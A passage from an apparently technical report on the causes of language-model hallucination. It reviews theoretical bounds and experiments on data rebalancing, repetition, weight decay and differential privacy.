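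A guardrail can therefore get around both versions of the theorem by making the model's probabilities less accurate. Miao and Kearns (2025) did this deliberately in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, and reduced hallucination by up to 40% by repeating a small share of the training examples. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a model that answers factual questions, since few users want it to invent plausible facts at the rate that calibration requires. However, its probabilities may become a worse guide to how far users should trust an answer.

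### The memory needed to reject falsehoods

To say "I don't know" when it should, a model has to distinguish the facts it has learned from everything else. The algorithm that Kalai and Vempala describe does this perfectly because it keeps the whole training set. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) asked how much memory the task requires.

Guo and Li consider a vast set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset are facts. Every other claim counts as false, so missing knowledge plays no part. The model stores some information about the facts, then gives any claim a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is a fact. Guo and Li proved that the minimum memory per fact equals the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the distributions of scores for facts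 and for false claims. This is a *rate-distortion theorem*, a result on how much information must be stored to keep errors below a given level.

They then worked out the most efficient scores when the penalty for errors is the log-loss used in training. Every fact receives the same high score. Most false claims receive zero, but a fraction $q$ of them receive exactly the same score as the facts, and

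$$\text{memory per fact} = \log_2\frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}$$

Each additional bit per fact halves the share of false claims that look like facts. With 10 bits, that share is about one in a thousand. But if there are a billion false claims for every true one, about a million of them still look like facts.

A model with too little memory, trained to minimise log-loss, will recall all the facts and give some falsehoods the same score, rather than forget some facts or become less confident about everything. Forgetting a fact means giving it a score near zero, which incurs an enormous loss, while accepting some falsehoods adds less. No cut-off on the score can then separate those falsehoods from the facts.

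A model could instead aim to reject some facts. If it rejects a share $r$ of the facts and accepts a share $f$ of the false claims, the minimum memory per fact is

$$(1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{f} + r\log_2\frac{r}{1-f} \text{ bits}$$

The next table applies this formula to a model that accepts every fact and to one that rejects half of them.

| Memory per fact | False claims accepted, all facts accepted | False claims accepted, half the facts rejected |
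|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 6.3% | 0.1% |

By this calculation, abstention can be very effective even when memory is limited, but the model has to refuse many questions it could have answered. The model would need unlimited memory to accept no false claims at all, unless it also rejected every fact.

Retrieval, in which the model looks up facts in an outside source, avoids the bound because the facts no longer have to fit in the model's parameters. Kalai and Vempala also recommend consulting a database, even one built only from the training data.

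### Training a model to recognise facts

Guo and Li tested the theory on small *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. They chose 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts and trained models with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters to distinguish them from other random strings. In every setting, some false strings received high scores that overlapped with the facts' scores. The models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made, so the theory describes them well.

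Guo and Li also varied the weight of the loss on facts, from a quarter to eight times that of the loss on false strings. A higher weight made the models recall the facts better, but the false strings that looked like facts increased sharply. The theory predicts no change in the share of such strings if memory stays the same. But the models also stored less information per fact, because training rewarded them less for telling facts from falsehoods. In one pair of runs, where facts made up 0.3% of all possible strings, the weight was raised from 1 to 4. By the formula, the resulting change in errors corresponds to a rise in $q$ from 33% to 40%.

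Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasise the rejection of false claims in training. This is harder in practice than in their experiment, because ordinary pre-training contains no labelled falsehoods and a convincing false claim about the world is much harder to produce than a random string of letters. Their models also only scored strings and wrote no text.

In an experiment a little closer to practice, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on either 10,000 random identification numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Across 12 runs, the model used 14–22% more information than the minimum. Pre-training made it learn faster but did not improve the trade-off, even for ISBNs, whose structure it might already have picked up.

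The models trained from scratch stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the fine-tuned model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the memory available for facts, and nobody knows how much of that memory a large commercial model uses for facts without a pattern. Memory may still be a problem even though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. In Guo and Li's solution, a model that is short of memory also recalls every fact, and its only errors are the false claims it accepts.

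The theorem treats all facts as equally common, but Guo and Li argue that models use their memory first for the patterns that reduce the loss most, such as grammar, and have little left for rare facts. They cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A shortage of memory could make over-generalisation worse in this way, because a common pattern takes less memory than its exceptions.

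### Facts and rules in the same small model

If facts and patterns compete for memory, teaching a model more facts might damage its ability to generalise. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) tests this in very small transformers. One task was to add and subtract single digits. The training data left out the four problems that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5), so a model could solve them only by applying what it had learned from the others. The other task was to memorise 50 statements about capital cities. Barron and White trained models on each task separately and then on both together, and tried each missing problem ten times.

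| Parameters (joint training) | Missing problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, capitals only | All additions, joint | Missing problems, joint | Capitals, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,140 | 40/40 | 8.2% | 31.2% | 0/40 | 2.0% |
| 6,640 | 0/40 | 100% | 95.0% | 0/40 | 87.6% |
| 22,680 | 0/40 | 100% | 98% | 0/40 | 100% |
| 10.65 million | 0/40 | 100% | 98% | 0/40 | 100% |

The smallest model could generalise but not memorise, and joint training made it fail at both. The three larger models could memorise but not generalise, whether or not the capitals were in the training data. Barron and White conclude that memorisation and generalisation conflict, and that training heavily for factual recall may weaken generalisation.

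The evidence for this is thin. Adding the capitals made only the smallest model worse at the missing problems, because the others had already failed them. There were only four such problems, and the smallest model had not really learned to add, since it scored 0% on additions with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits. The largest model had ample room for 50 capitals and still did not find the rule, so a shortage of memory cannot explain its failure. The results suggest that a model with very little capacity can lose a rule when it also has to learn facts, but they give little reason to expect the same of models a million times larger.

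### Avoiding falsehoods at the cost of breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked whether a model with unlimited memory and ever-growing training data could eventually stop making errors. In their setting, a *language* is an infinite set of valid strings, and producing any string outside it counts as a hallucination. An opponent chooses a language from a list given to the learner, then reveals its strings one at a time, so that each eventually appears. After each string, the learner must produce one that the opponent has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid.

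Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that success is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that a learner usually cannot work out which language it is seeing.

A learner can eventually produce only valid strings without determining which language it is learning. Suppose the valid strings are either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. A learner that always produces a number larger than any it has seen will eventually pass the missing number, if there is one, and make no more errors. But if the learner has not seen 7, it cannot determine whether 7 is invalid or has just not appeared yet, so it cannot safely produce 7.

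*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes a trade-off of this kind, between validity and breadth, in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm. They had left open whether any algorithm could avoid it. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that in most cases none can. They define breadth as the ability to eventually produce every valid string missing from the training data. If the learner cannot identify the language, it cannot have breadth without hallucinating. The proof covers all models that generate text one token at a time. Its main idea is that if a learner could produce every valid string and no others, one could identify the language by comparing what the learner can produce with each language on the list.

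Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. If someone tells the learner that 7 is invalid, it can safely produce all the other numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with such examples a learner can achieve breadth without hallucination for every countable list, and they suggest that feedback after pre-training could provide them. Guo and Li recommend training models to reject falsehoods for a different reason, so the advice does not depend on a single theory.

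The loss of breadth may also be moderate. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that works for any countable list of candidate languages. It eventually makes no errors and still covers at least half of the target language. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent may itself reveal the other half.

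Panigrahi and colleagues then let the learner make errors for ever, as long as they are rare enough. In one of their examples, the strings come in groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each group is either entirely valid or entirely invalid. Once the opponent reveals one string of a group, the learner can safely use the others, so it has to guess only when the opponent has used up a group. After a million steps it has guessed at most about 1,400 times, which gives an error rate of at most about 0.14%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. But the opponent can arrange the groups so that the errors never stop.

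Other collections of languages are harder. For any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but not at a lower one. They also constructed collections with a minimum error rate and a separate maximum breadth, where accepting more errors does not increase breadth. A model therefore cannot always trade more errors for more breadth, though the theorems do not establish how often it can.

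These minimum error rates apply only to uncountable collections. There are only countably many computer programs, so any collection whose languages can all be described by programs is countable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on such a collection, but that number may be enormous, and their opponent can choose the order of the examples to mislead the learner. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that when the examples are random, a learner that gives up breadth can make its chance of error fall exponentially as the data grow. How fast it falls depends on the unknown source of the data, so a developer could not use the result to predict how often a particular model will hallucinate.

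## Does rebalancing the training data reduce hallucination?

If frequent facts override rarer ones, evening out the training data might reduce hallucination. This can be done by repeating the rare facts or removing some of the common ones. Several experiments have reduced hallucination, or improved recall of facts, by changing how often facts appear. However, some made the data more even and others less even, and most did not measure overshadowing.

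The toy model shows what balance can achieve and what it costs. Suppose the shared words keep a weight of 0.7 and only the ratio of common to rare examples changes:

| Common to rare examples | Common question: p(A) | Rare question: p(B) | No distinguishing word: p(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 2:1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1:1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

At 1:1, the model gives the correct answer to each question the higher probability, and even 2:1 is enough to get both right if the software always picks the more probable answer. Balancing the data also strengthens the training pressure to reduce the weight on the shared words. The average loss rises from 0.019 to 0.43 per answer, so learning to rely on the distinguishing word lowers the loss about 23 times as much as it did before.

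The last column shows the drawback of rebalancing. Suppose that A is a common illness, B is a rare one with the same symptoms, and the distinguishing word is a test result. Before the test, A is the right diagnosis for 100 patients out of 101, but a model trained on balanced data gives it a probability of only one half. The model cannot learn the true base rate because the balanced data don't contain it, even if the model uses test results well.

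### Corrections borrowed from classification

Imbalanced data is an old problem in machine learning. A spam filter that receives 100 ordinary messages for each spam message can be right 99% of the time without flagging anything. Developers usually correct for this by giving each spam message more weight in the loss, or by adjusting the filter's scores for the two classes.

Zhang and colleagues considered such corrections unsuitable for text generation. The developer of a spam filter can count the examples in each of its two classes, but whether a fact is rare in text depends on which other facts share its wording. In the location set, most answers were Dubai and Istanbul was rare, but raising the score of "Istanbul" everywhere would cause errors in questions about other cities. A developer would need to list every condition in the training text that might overshadow another, which the group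 considered intractable.

This objection applies to finding the imbalances, not to correcting them. It is weaker for a small fine-tuning set, where a developer could count the examples in each group. Zhang and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by calling for better-balanced training data, but the only remedy they tested works at run time.

The fine-tuning experiments still give a rough idea of what balancing might achieve. Reducing the imbalance from 100:1 to 10:1 lowered the relative hallucination rate of Llama-2-7B by 12% to 35%, depending on the task, so most of the errors remained.

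### Repeating a few examples many times

Miao and Kearns (February 2026) tested how the frequency of facts in the training data affects hallucination. They started from Kalai and Vempala's theorem that the minimum hallucination rate is roughly the monofact rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) minus the model's miscalibration. This suggests that hallucination could be reduced by having fewer facts that appear only once or by making the model's probabilities less accurate.

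To vary the monofact rate, they gave each fact a random number of copies drawn from a *Pareto distribution*, in which the share of facts with more than $x$ copies is $x^{-\gamma}$. One fact in ten has more than 10 copies when $\gamma = 1$, and one in a hundred when $\gamma = 2$. They then drew training examples at random from all the copies, so a low $\gamma$ led to many repeated facts and a low monofact rate.

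Their simplest experiments used facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained *bigram models*, which predict each entry from the one before it. Such a model can easily combine parts of true facts into a false statement. After "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya", it might predict a Spider-Man film, because it chooses the film from Zendaya's name alone. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

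Miao and Kearns then kept the monofact rate fixed and upweighted some statements by adding an extra count for each pair of neighbouring entries in them. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the training data, halved hallucination in some cases. The benefit was greatest when the monofact rate was high. It disappeared when they upweighted every statement, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

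They next fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. They generated 10,000 of these, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, field of study, job title and employer, and again used Pareto distributions to vary how often each appeared. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Two measures tracked the models' errors:

- *Inaccuracy* is the error rate when the model completes a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is".
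- The *hallucination rate* is the share of false statements when the model writes freely. This is narrower than the definition used elsewhere in this report, which covers both kinds of error.

The largest reduction in hallucination among the main results was with T5-small, trained on data with a monofact rate of about 28%. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while inaccuracy dipped slightly and then settled near its earlier level. Without the repetition, hallucination stayed higher but inaccuracy kept falling slowly, so the model missed some of the accuracy gain that ordinary training would have brought.

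The intervention is also larger than "5% of examples" suggests. If each chosen example appears ten times and every other example once, the chosen ones make up about a third of the training data in that stage.

The results depended heavily on the type of model and the timing:

| Models | Upweighting late | Upweighting early | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Less hallucination | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
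| GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large | More hallucination | 8–10% less hallucination | Little or no effect |

T5 has one network that reads the input and another that writes the output, whereas GPT-2, like most current chatbots, uses a single network for both. So the 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide for chatbots than the 40%, though all four models are tiny by current standards. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs respond differently to changes in the data during training, but they did not test this. If they are right, a developer could make hallucination worse by copying the schedule that worked for T5.

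Of the settings tested, repeating 15% of the examples five times late in training reduced hallucination the most relative to the compute used. The largest reduction overall was 62%, which took 2.5 times the compute of ordinary training.

Miao and Kearns attribute the effect to a shift in confidence. The upweighted model puts more probability on facts it has learned well, so it is less likely to produce something from the uncertain remainder, where true and false statements look alike. But a model can also hallucinate less without having learned any more facts, by repeatedly writing about the same few people, much like the learners in the previous section that avoided errors by giving up breadth. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal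 features.

They chose which examples to upweight at random, but suggest that repeating facts that appear only once would work better. The overshadowing account also supports this choice, because repeating rare facts would reduce the imbalance ratio. Neither group has tested it.

### An attempt to replicate the effect

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram experiment with simpler facts, each combining a person, a food and a place. They designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations as true. They trained the model on 200 examples, adding ten extra copies of each one they upweighted, and had it generate 3,000 statements. Upweighting reduced hallucination only modestly, and hallucination did not fall steadily as they upweighted more examples.

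This was a small test, but it weakens the case for expecting a large benefit everywhere. Ramesh and colleagues also tested *differential privacy*, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example, usually by adding random noise. When they added such noise to the bigram counts, hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise. Both interventions distort the model's probabilities, but upweighting moves probability towards observed facts, while noise spreads some of it to combinations that never occurred. Miscalibration therefore lowers the theoretical minimum rate of hallucination, but whether the actual rate falls depends on which outputs gain probability.

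In Guo and Li's experiments on recognising facts, putting extra weight on the facts made more false strings look like facts, which is another reason for caution. However, they increased the weight on all the facts rather than on a selected few.

### How uneven data can both help and harm

Zhang and colleagues blame imbalance for hallucination, yet Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination with uneven data. The results are compatible because the two groups varied different quantities and measured different kinds of error. The imbalance ratio compares a rare fact with a common fact that shares most of its words. The monofact rate counts facts that appear only once, whatever the other facts look like. Consider three training sets of 100 statements, all answering questions with nearly the same wording:

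| Training set | Monofact rate | Largest imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 facts, once each | 100% | 1:1 |
| 10 facts, ten times each | 0% | 1:1 |
| One fact 90 times, ten facts once each | 10% | 90:1 |

The set of 100 different facts is even, but every fact in it is a monofact, so the theorem predicts a great deal of hallucination when a calibrated model writes freely. The set with one dominant fact is extremely uneven and has a low monofact rate. A model that wrote freely and matched that set's frequencies would state the dominant fact 90% of the time, so its hallucination rate would be only 10% even if everything else it wrote were false. But a user who asked that model about the ten rare facts would get a false answer every time. Zhang and colleagues measured errors on questions of this kind.

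The set with ten copies of each fact does well on both measures, which suggests that repetition helps, rather than unevenness. The Pareto experiments cannot separate the two. Each training set had the same number of examples, so sets with more repeats covered fewer people. A fairer comparison would keep the number of people fixed and vary only how evenly the examples were divided among them.

Upweighting creates an imbalance because the model sees a repeated biography about ten times as often as one that appears once. If this caused overshadowing, the model should have become worse at questions about the people it saw less often. Miao and Kearns reported only the overall inaccuracy, which stopped improving. That figure could combine a gain on the repeated 5% with a loss on the rest.

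There is also reason to expect less overshadowing here than in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where all the common examples had the same answer, such as Dubai. Several hundred repeated biographies contain several hundred different birth dates, so no single date becomes the default. Whether uneven data cause over-generalisation therefore depends both on how frequent the common examples are and on whether they have the same answer.

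### Uneven data early, even data later

The best distribution of facts may also change during training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies and tracked what it learned. They reworded each person's biography every time it appeared, and tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

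Learning went through three stages. The model soon learned how common each answer was overall, for example which universities appeared most often. It then stopped improving for a long time, performing no better than a model that ignored people's names. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals. During the plateau, the model was in much the same state as the toy model at $w = 1$, where the answer depends only on the words that the questions share.

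The plateau ends when the model has developed attention patterns that pick out the name. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, and the plateau disappeared. The plateau's length was also nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. A model that is trained on the same person more often is more likely to learn that the answers depend on who the person is.

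They then made some people more common than others. If people are ranked by how often they appear, the person at rank $k$ had a probability proportional to

$$k^{-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, everyone appears equally often. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. With 10,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common person appears about 630 times as often as the least common.

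After the plateau, evenly distributed data worked better, because the model learned about the rarest people last. The best fixed distribution was therefore a compromise, and it was more uneven when training was short or there were many people. When Zucchet and colleagues instead trained the model on a subset of people first and then on everyone, it stored more knowledge than with any fixed distribution they compared it with.

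This may help explain why Huang and colleagues found that overshadowing ended sooner at higher imbalance ratios, although their training sets at those ratios also held fewer rare facts. If uneven data help a model learn which token to attend to, a higher ratio could also speed up recovery. The schedule also resembles the early upweighting that helped GPT-2, but those models were already pre-trained and probably had many of the attention patterns they needed.

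The schedule improves recall of people in the training data, but does not stop the model from inventing facts about others. As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its probabilities still gave some indication of which answers might be invented. Zucchet and colleagues trained the model only on biographies and did not test its general capability.

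### How common a fact must be in pre-training

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for developers to control, but most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. How often a fact appears in the pre-training data predicts fairly well whether the model will recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this in OLMo at six points during its training, across many languages. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found it in Pythia-12B. The combined frequency of all the subject's names generally predicted accuracy better than the frequency of the name used in the question, which suggests that different wordings of a fact support one another. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on facts that appeared up to 128 times, and the gap was smaller for facts that appeared at least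 1,000 times.

These are correlations, and rare facts may be harder for other reasons. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, controlled the frequencies by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text. They found that a model learned very few of the biographies until their share of the training text passed a threshold. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies at a 30% share, but reached about 80% accuracy at 40%.

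Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. In one run, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing, because biographies were only a fifth of the text. Learning depended on how often a fact appeared relative to everything else the model could be learning.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for limited capacity. Storing a fact reduces the loss only when that fact comes up. If it comes up too rarely, the model reduces its average loss more by using the same capacity for patterns in web text. For a fact to be worth learning, its frequency must exceed a threshold that falls with the model's size $M$:

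$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow, and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the biography frequencies above. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and experiments gave 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model twice as large can learn facts that are less than half as common. Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models showed a similar trend, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency. This matters for the claim that larger models suffer more from overshadowing, because although they may generalise more strongly, they also store rarer facts.

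The threshold suggests a surprising remedy, which is to throw facts away. If biographies keep the same share of the training text but there are fewer of them, each one appears more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model:

| Biographies kept | Accuracy on the original set |
|---|---|
| 100% | near 0% |
| 62.5% | near 0% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

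With a quarter of the biographies kept, the model learned roughly 94% of them. With 56.25% kept, it learned about 71% of them, which was roughly 70% more biographies in total. Because the model always had to give an answer, it gave fewer false answers whenever its accuracy rose. But the remedy is risky to tune, because keeping slightly more, 62.5%, returned accuracy to almost zero.

They also found a way to raise the frequency without discarding anything. To a set of real Wikipedia biographies, they added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographies in the training text the same. Since a short entry takes few tokens, each fact appeared more often. When the entries totalled 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts as before, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. Discarding half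 of the biographies gave a fourfold gain.

Gu and colleagues checked how their remedies affected general capability, which few studies do. They measured the loss on web text and the average score on five other tasks, and treated a drop of more than 2% in that score as unacceptable. Simply raising the share of invented biographies to 30% reduced the score by 2.09% and still taught the model almost none of them. Both remedies stayed within the limit, though in the Wikipedia experiments this was partly because they stopped training if the loss on web text rose too far.

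### Flattening the frequencies

Discarding biographies at random makes each remaining one more common, but it doesn't even out how often different facts appear. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, used the training loss to choose which examples to keep, aiming both to limit the number of facts and to flatten their frequencies. They showed that when the training data contain more facts than a model has room for, the model recalls fewer facts than it could store. An uneven distribution of facts makes this worse.

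*Cram Less to Fit More* pre-trained a model with 110 million parameters on Wikipedia text in this way. The model memorised 1.3 times as many facts as with ordinary training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the text. The paper's lay summary reports no loss of general language abilities, but gives no figure.

Ye and colleagues and Zucchet and colleagues both found that evenly distributed data help once a model is storing facts. Ye and colleagues found this in a model that had too little room for its facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that uneven data help earlier in training, by speeding up the stage before a model learns individual facts. Even sampling also helped with video in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026), which studied a *world model*, a model that generates video of what will follow an action. Sampling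 evenly across tasks instead of video frames improved the model's predictions and reduced all three of the paper's indicators of hallucination.

Users may still ask about the removed facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that a model can give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Pruning therefore increases the number of correct answers overall but makes some errors certain, unless the model can look those facts up or decline to answer. A method that removes whatever is hard to learn may also remove the exceptions already at risk from over-generalisation.

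Repeating facts may also make a model worse at other tasks. Developers usually *deduplicate* pre-training text by removing repeated passages. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which careful deduplication reduced memorisation and often improved overall performance, while too much repetition could harm performance. Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the policy of always deduplicating. They did not test reasoning or performance on general benchmarks, and they acknowledge that excessive repetition could impair tasks that depend on rules, such as arithmetic or counting the letters in a word.

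But a developer can repeat a fact in different words. Zucchet and colleagues used new wordings each time, and Gu and colleagues added short entries to the longer biographies. Deduplication removes copies of the text, so it would leave most of these rewordings in place. Rewording is therefore a more promising way to help a model learn a rare fact than copying it ten times, although neither group tested whether it helps when the model could answer with a more common fact that has nearly the same wording.

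## Does regularisation reduce hallucination or increase it?

Regularisation is any constraint in training that keeps a model simpler or closer to a reference. Developers usually use it to stop a model from memorising quirks of its training data, so it does better on new cases. But an exception to a common pattern can look just like a quirk. If a model hallucinates because it generalises too much, a constraint that encourages generalisation could make the problem worse.

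In the toy model, this would happen if a constraint raised the weight on the shared words, $w$, from 0.4 to 0.7, which would make the model answer the rare question with A instead of B. Suppose that using the distinguishing word makes the model more complex, and that training penalises this by adding $c(1-w)$ to the average loss. With $c = 0.026$, training settles at $w = 0.4$, and with $c = 0.042$ it settles at $w = 0.7$. This modest increase in the penalty makes the model's answer wrong, while the average loss rises only from 0.009 to 0.019. If the data were balanced, $w$ would stay at zero under either penalty, because ignoring the distinguishing word would raise the average loss far more.

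Not every constraint works like this. Weight decay and differential privacy limit what the model can store about individual cases, so they can blur rare facts. Label smoothing lowers the probability that the model learns to give its preferred answer, which can temper false confidence without changing which answer comes first. (Developers also use penalties in fine-tuning to protect facts the model already has, which is a separate purpose.)

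### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter $\theta$ slightly towards zero at each update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Training on common examples repeatedly restores the parameters they depend on. A parameter that serves only one rare fact is seldom restored, so we might expect weight decay to shrink it more.

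Zhang and colleagues used weight decay to test whether more generalisation leads to more hallucination. For one parameter, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio that they used to measure generalisation is

$$r = \frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g}$$

where $g$ is the gradient for a single training example, meaning how steeply the loss on that example changes with the parameter. If ten examples push the parameter with a strength of +1 and one with −1, the ratio is about 2. With 100 examples against one, it is about 25.

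In models fine-tuned on random tokens, both the ratio and the hallucination rate rose with stronger weight decay, even though the data stayed the same.

However, weight decay also makes it harder for a model to fit its training data. Huang, Yan and colleagues found that overshadowing can disappear with longer training, so stronger decay may only have delayed the recovery. The higher ratio does not rule out a delay, because gradients still tend to agree while a model has common examples left to learn. A direct test of generalisation would check whether the model was better at answering new wordings of the common questions.

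The experiment was also small and artificial, with random tokens and models of at most 7 billion parameters. With the group's standard settings, weight decay shrank the parameters by only one part in ten million per update, so it probably contributed little to the errors in their other experiments.

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, tested weight decay on ordinary language. They trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. As they increased the decay, the loss on tokens that appeared only one to three times rose sharply, while the loss on the most frequent tokens barely changed. In one set of runs, they also calculated an average that gave every distinct token equal weight, however often it appeared:

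| Weight decay | Ordinary average loss | Loss with tokens weighted equally | Accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Most of the damage does not show up in the ordinary average. But accuracy hardly changed, because the models gave rare tokens less probability yet almost always still ranked the right token first. In terms of the toy model, $w$ rose but seldom passed the switching point. These figures are also for text the models had trained on, and they measure rare tokens, whereas a rare fact may consist entirely of common words.

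Lowering weight decay to protect rare facts could make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pre-trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, common sense and safety. Models did best after fine-tuning when the decay in pre-training was stronger than the usual 0.1. The best value was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one trained on 140, even though 0.1 gave that last model a lower loss at the end of pre-training. None of the twelve tasks was designed to test recall of rare facts, so stronger decay could improve reasoning and still make a model worse at recalling exceptions.

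The effect of weight decay also depends on how often the training text repeats. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary language models of 1 billion parameters with and without weight decay. The models learned faster without it when they saw each text once, but removing it severely worsened their loss on new text and their benchmark scores when they trained on the same text many times. Developers who repeat rare facts to rebalance the data may therefore need some weight decay to prevent overfitting, even though it could make those facts harder to learn.

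### Differential privacy

Developers use differential privacy to protect personal data, not to reduce hallucination. But it is an extreme case of a constraint that stops a model from learning much from any one example. During training, the software *clips* the gradient from each example, which means shortening it if it exceeds a maximum length $C$. It then adds random noise to the total:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{clip}(g_i, C) + \text{noise}\right)$$

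The *privacy budget*, $\varepsilon$, is lower when the protection is stricter. Without privacy, it is infinite.

Clipping affects exceptions most, because once a model has learned the common pattern, its largest gradients come from the cases it still gets wrong. In the toy model at $w = 0.7$, the single rare example provides about three-quarters of the pressure to reduce $w$. Clipping every gradient to a maximum length of 1 would cut that pressure by about half, and the entire reduction would come from the rare example's share.

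Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that its pre-training data could not have contained. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science, mixed with 20,000 others. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. A second model split the result into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The factual score is the percentage of claims that passed:

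| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

All the drops from the non-private model were statistically significant except the one for AI articles at $\varepsilon = 16$. Human raters compared the same two models on 30 AI topics. Among the articles with higher factual scores, they gave the non-private model's claims an average accuracy of 0.51 and the private model's 0.43. Among those with lower scores, they rated the two models about equally.

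Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucination. Compared with GPT-J before fine-tuning, though, the private models did about as well on AI and slightly better on science, so private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the knowledge GPT-J had from pre-training. The private models mainly failed to gain the knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning provided, and wrote confident articles anyway.

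Private training made the model's output distributions flatter, so the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the probability became larger. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes random draws more varied, has a similar effect but preserves the order of the candidates. On the new articles, private training also changed the order, which could put a wrong token ahead of the right one. On older articles, the order and the rate of hallucination both stayed the same. This suggests that the flattening matters less than whether the right answer keeps its rank.

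The private models also tended to repeat the same false statements across attempts. Over-generalisation would cause this, but Ramesh and colleagues did not check whether the repeated statements were correct answers to more common questions.

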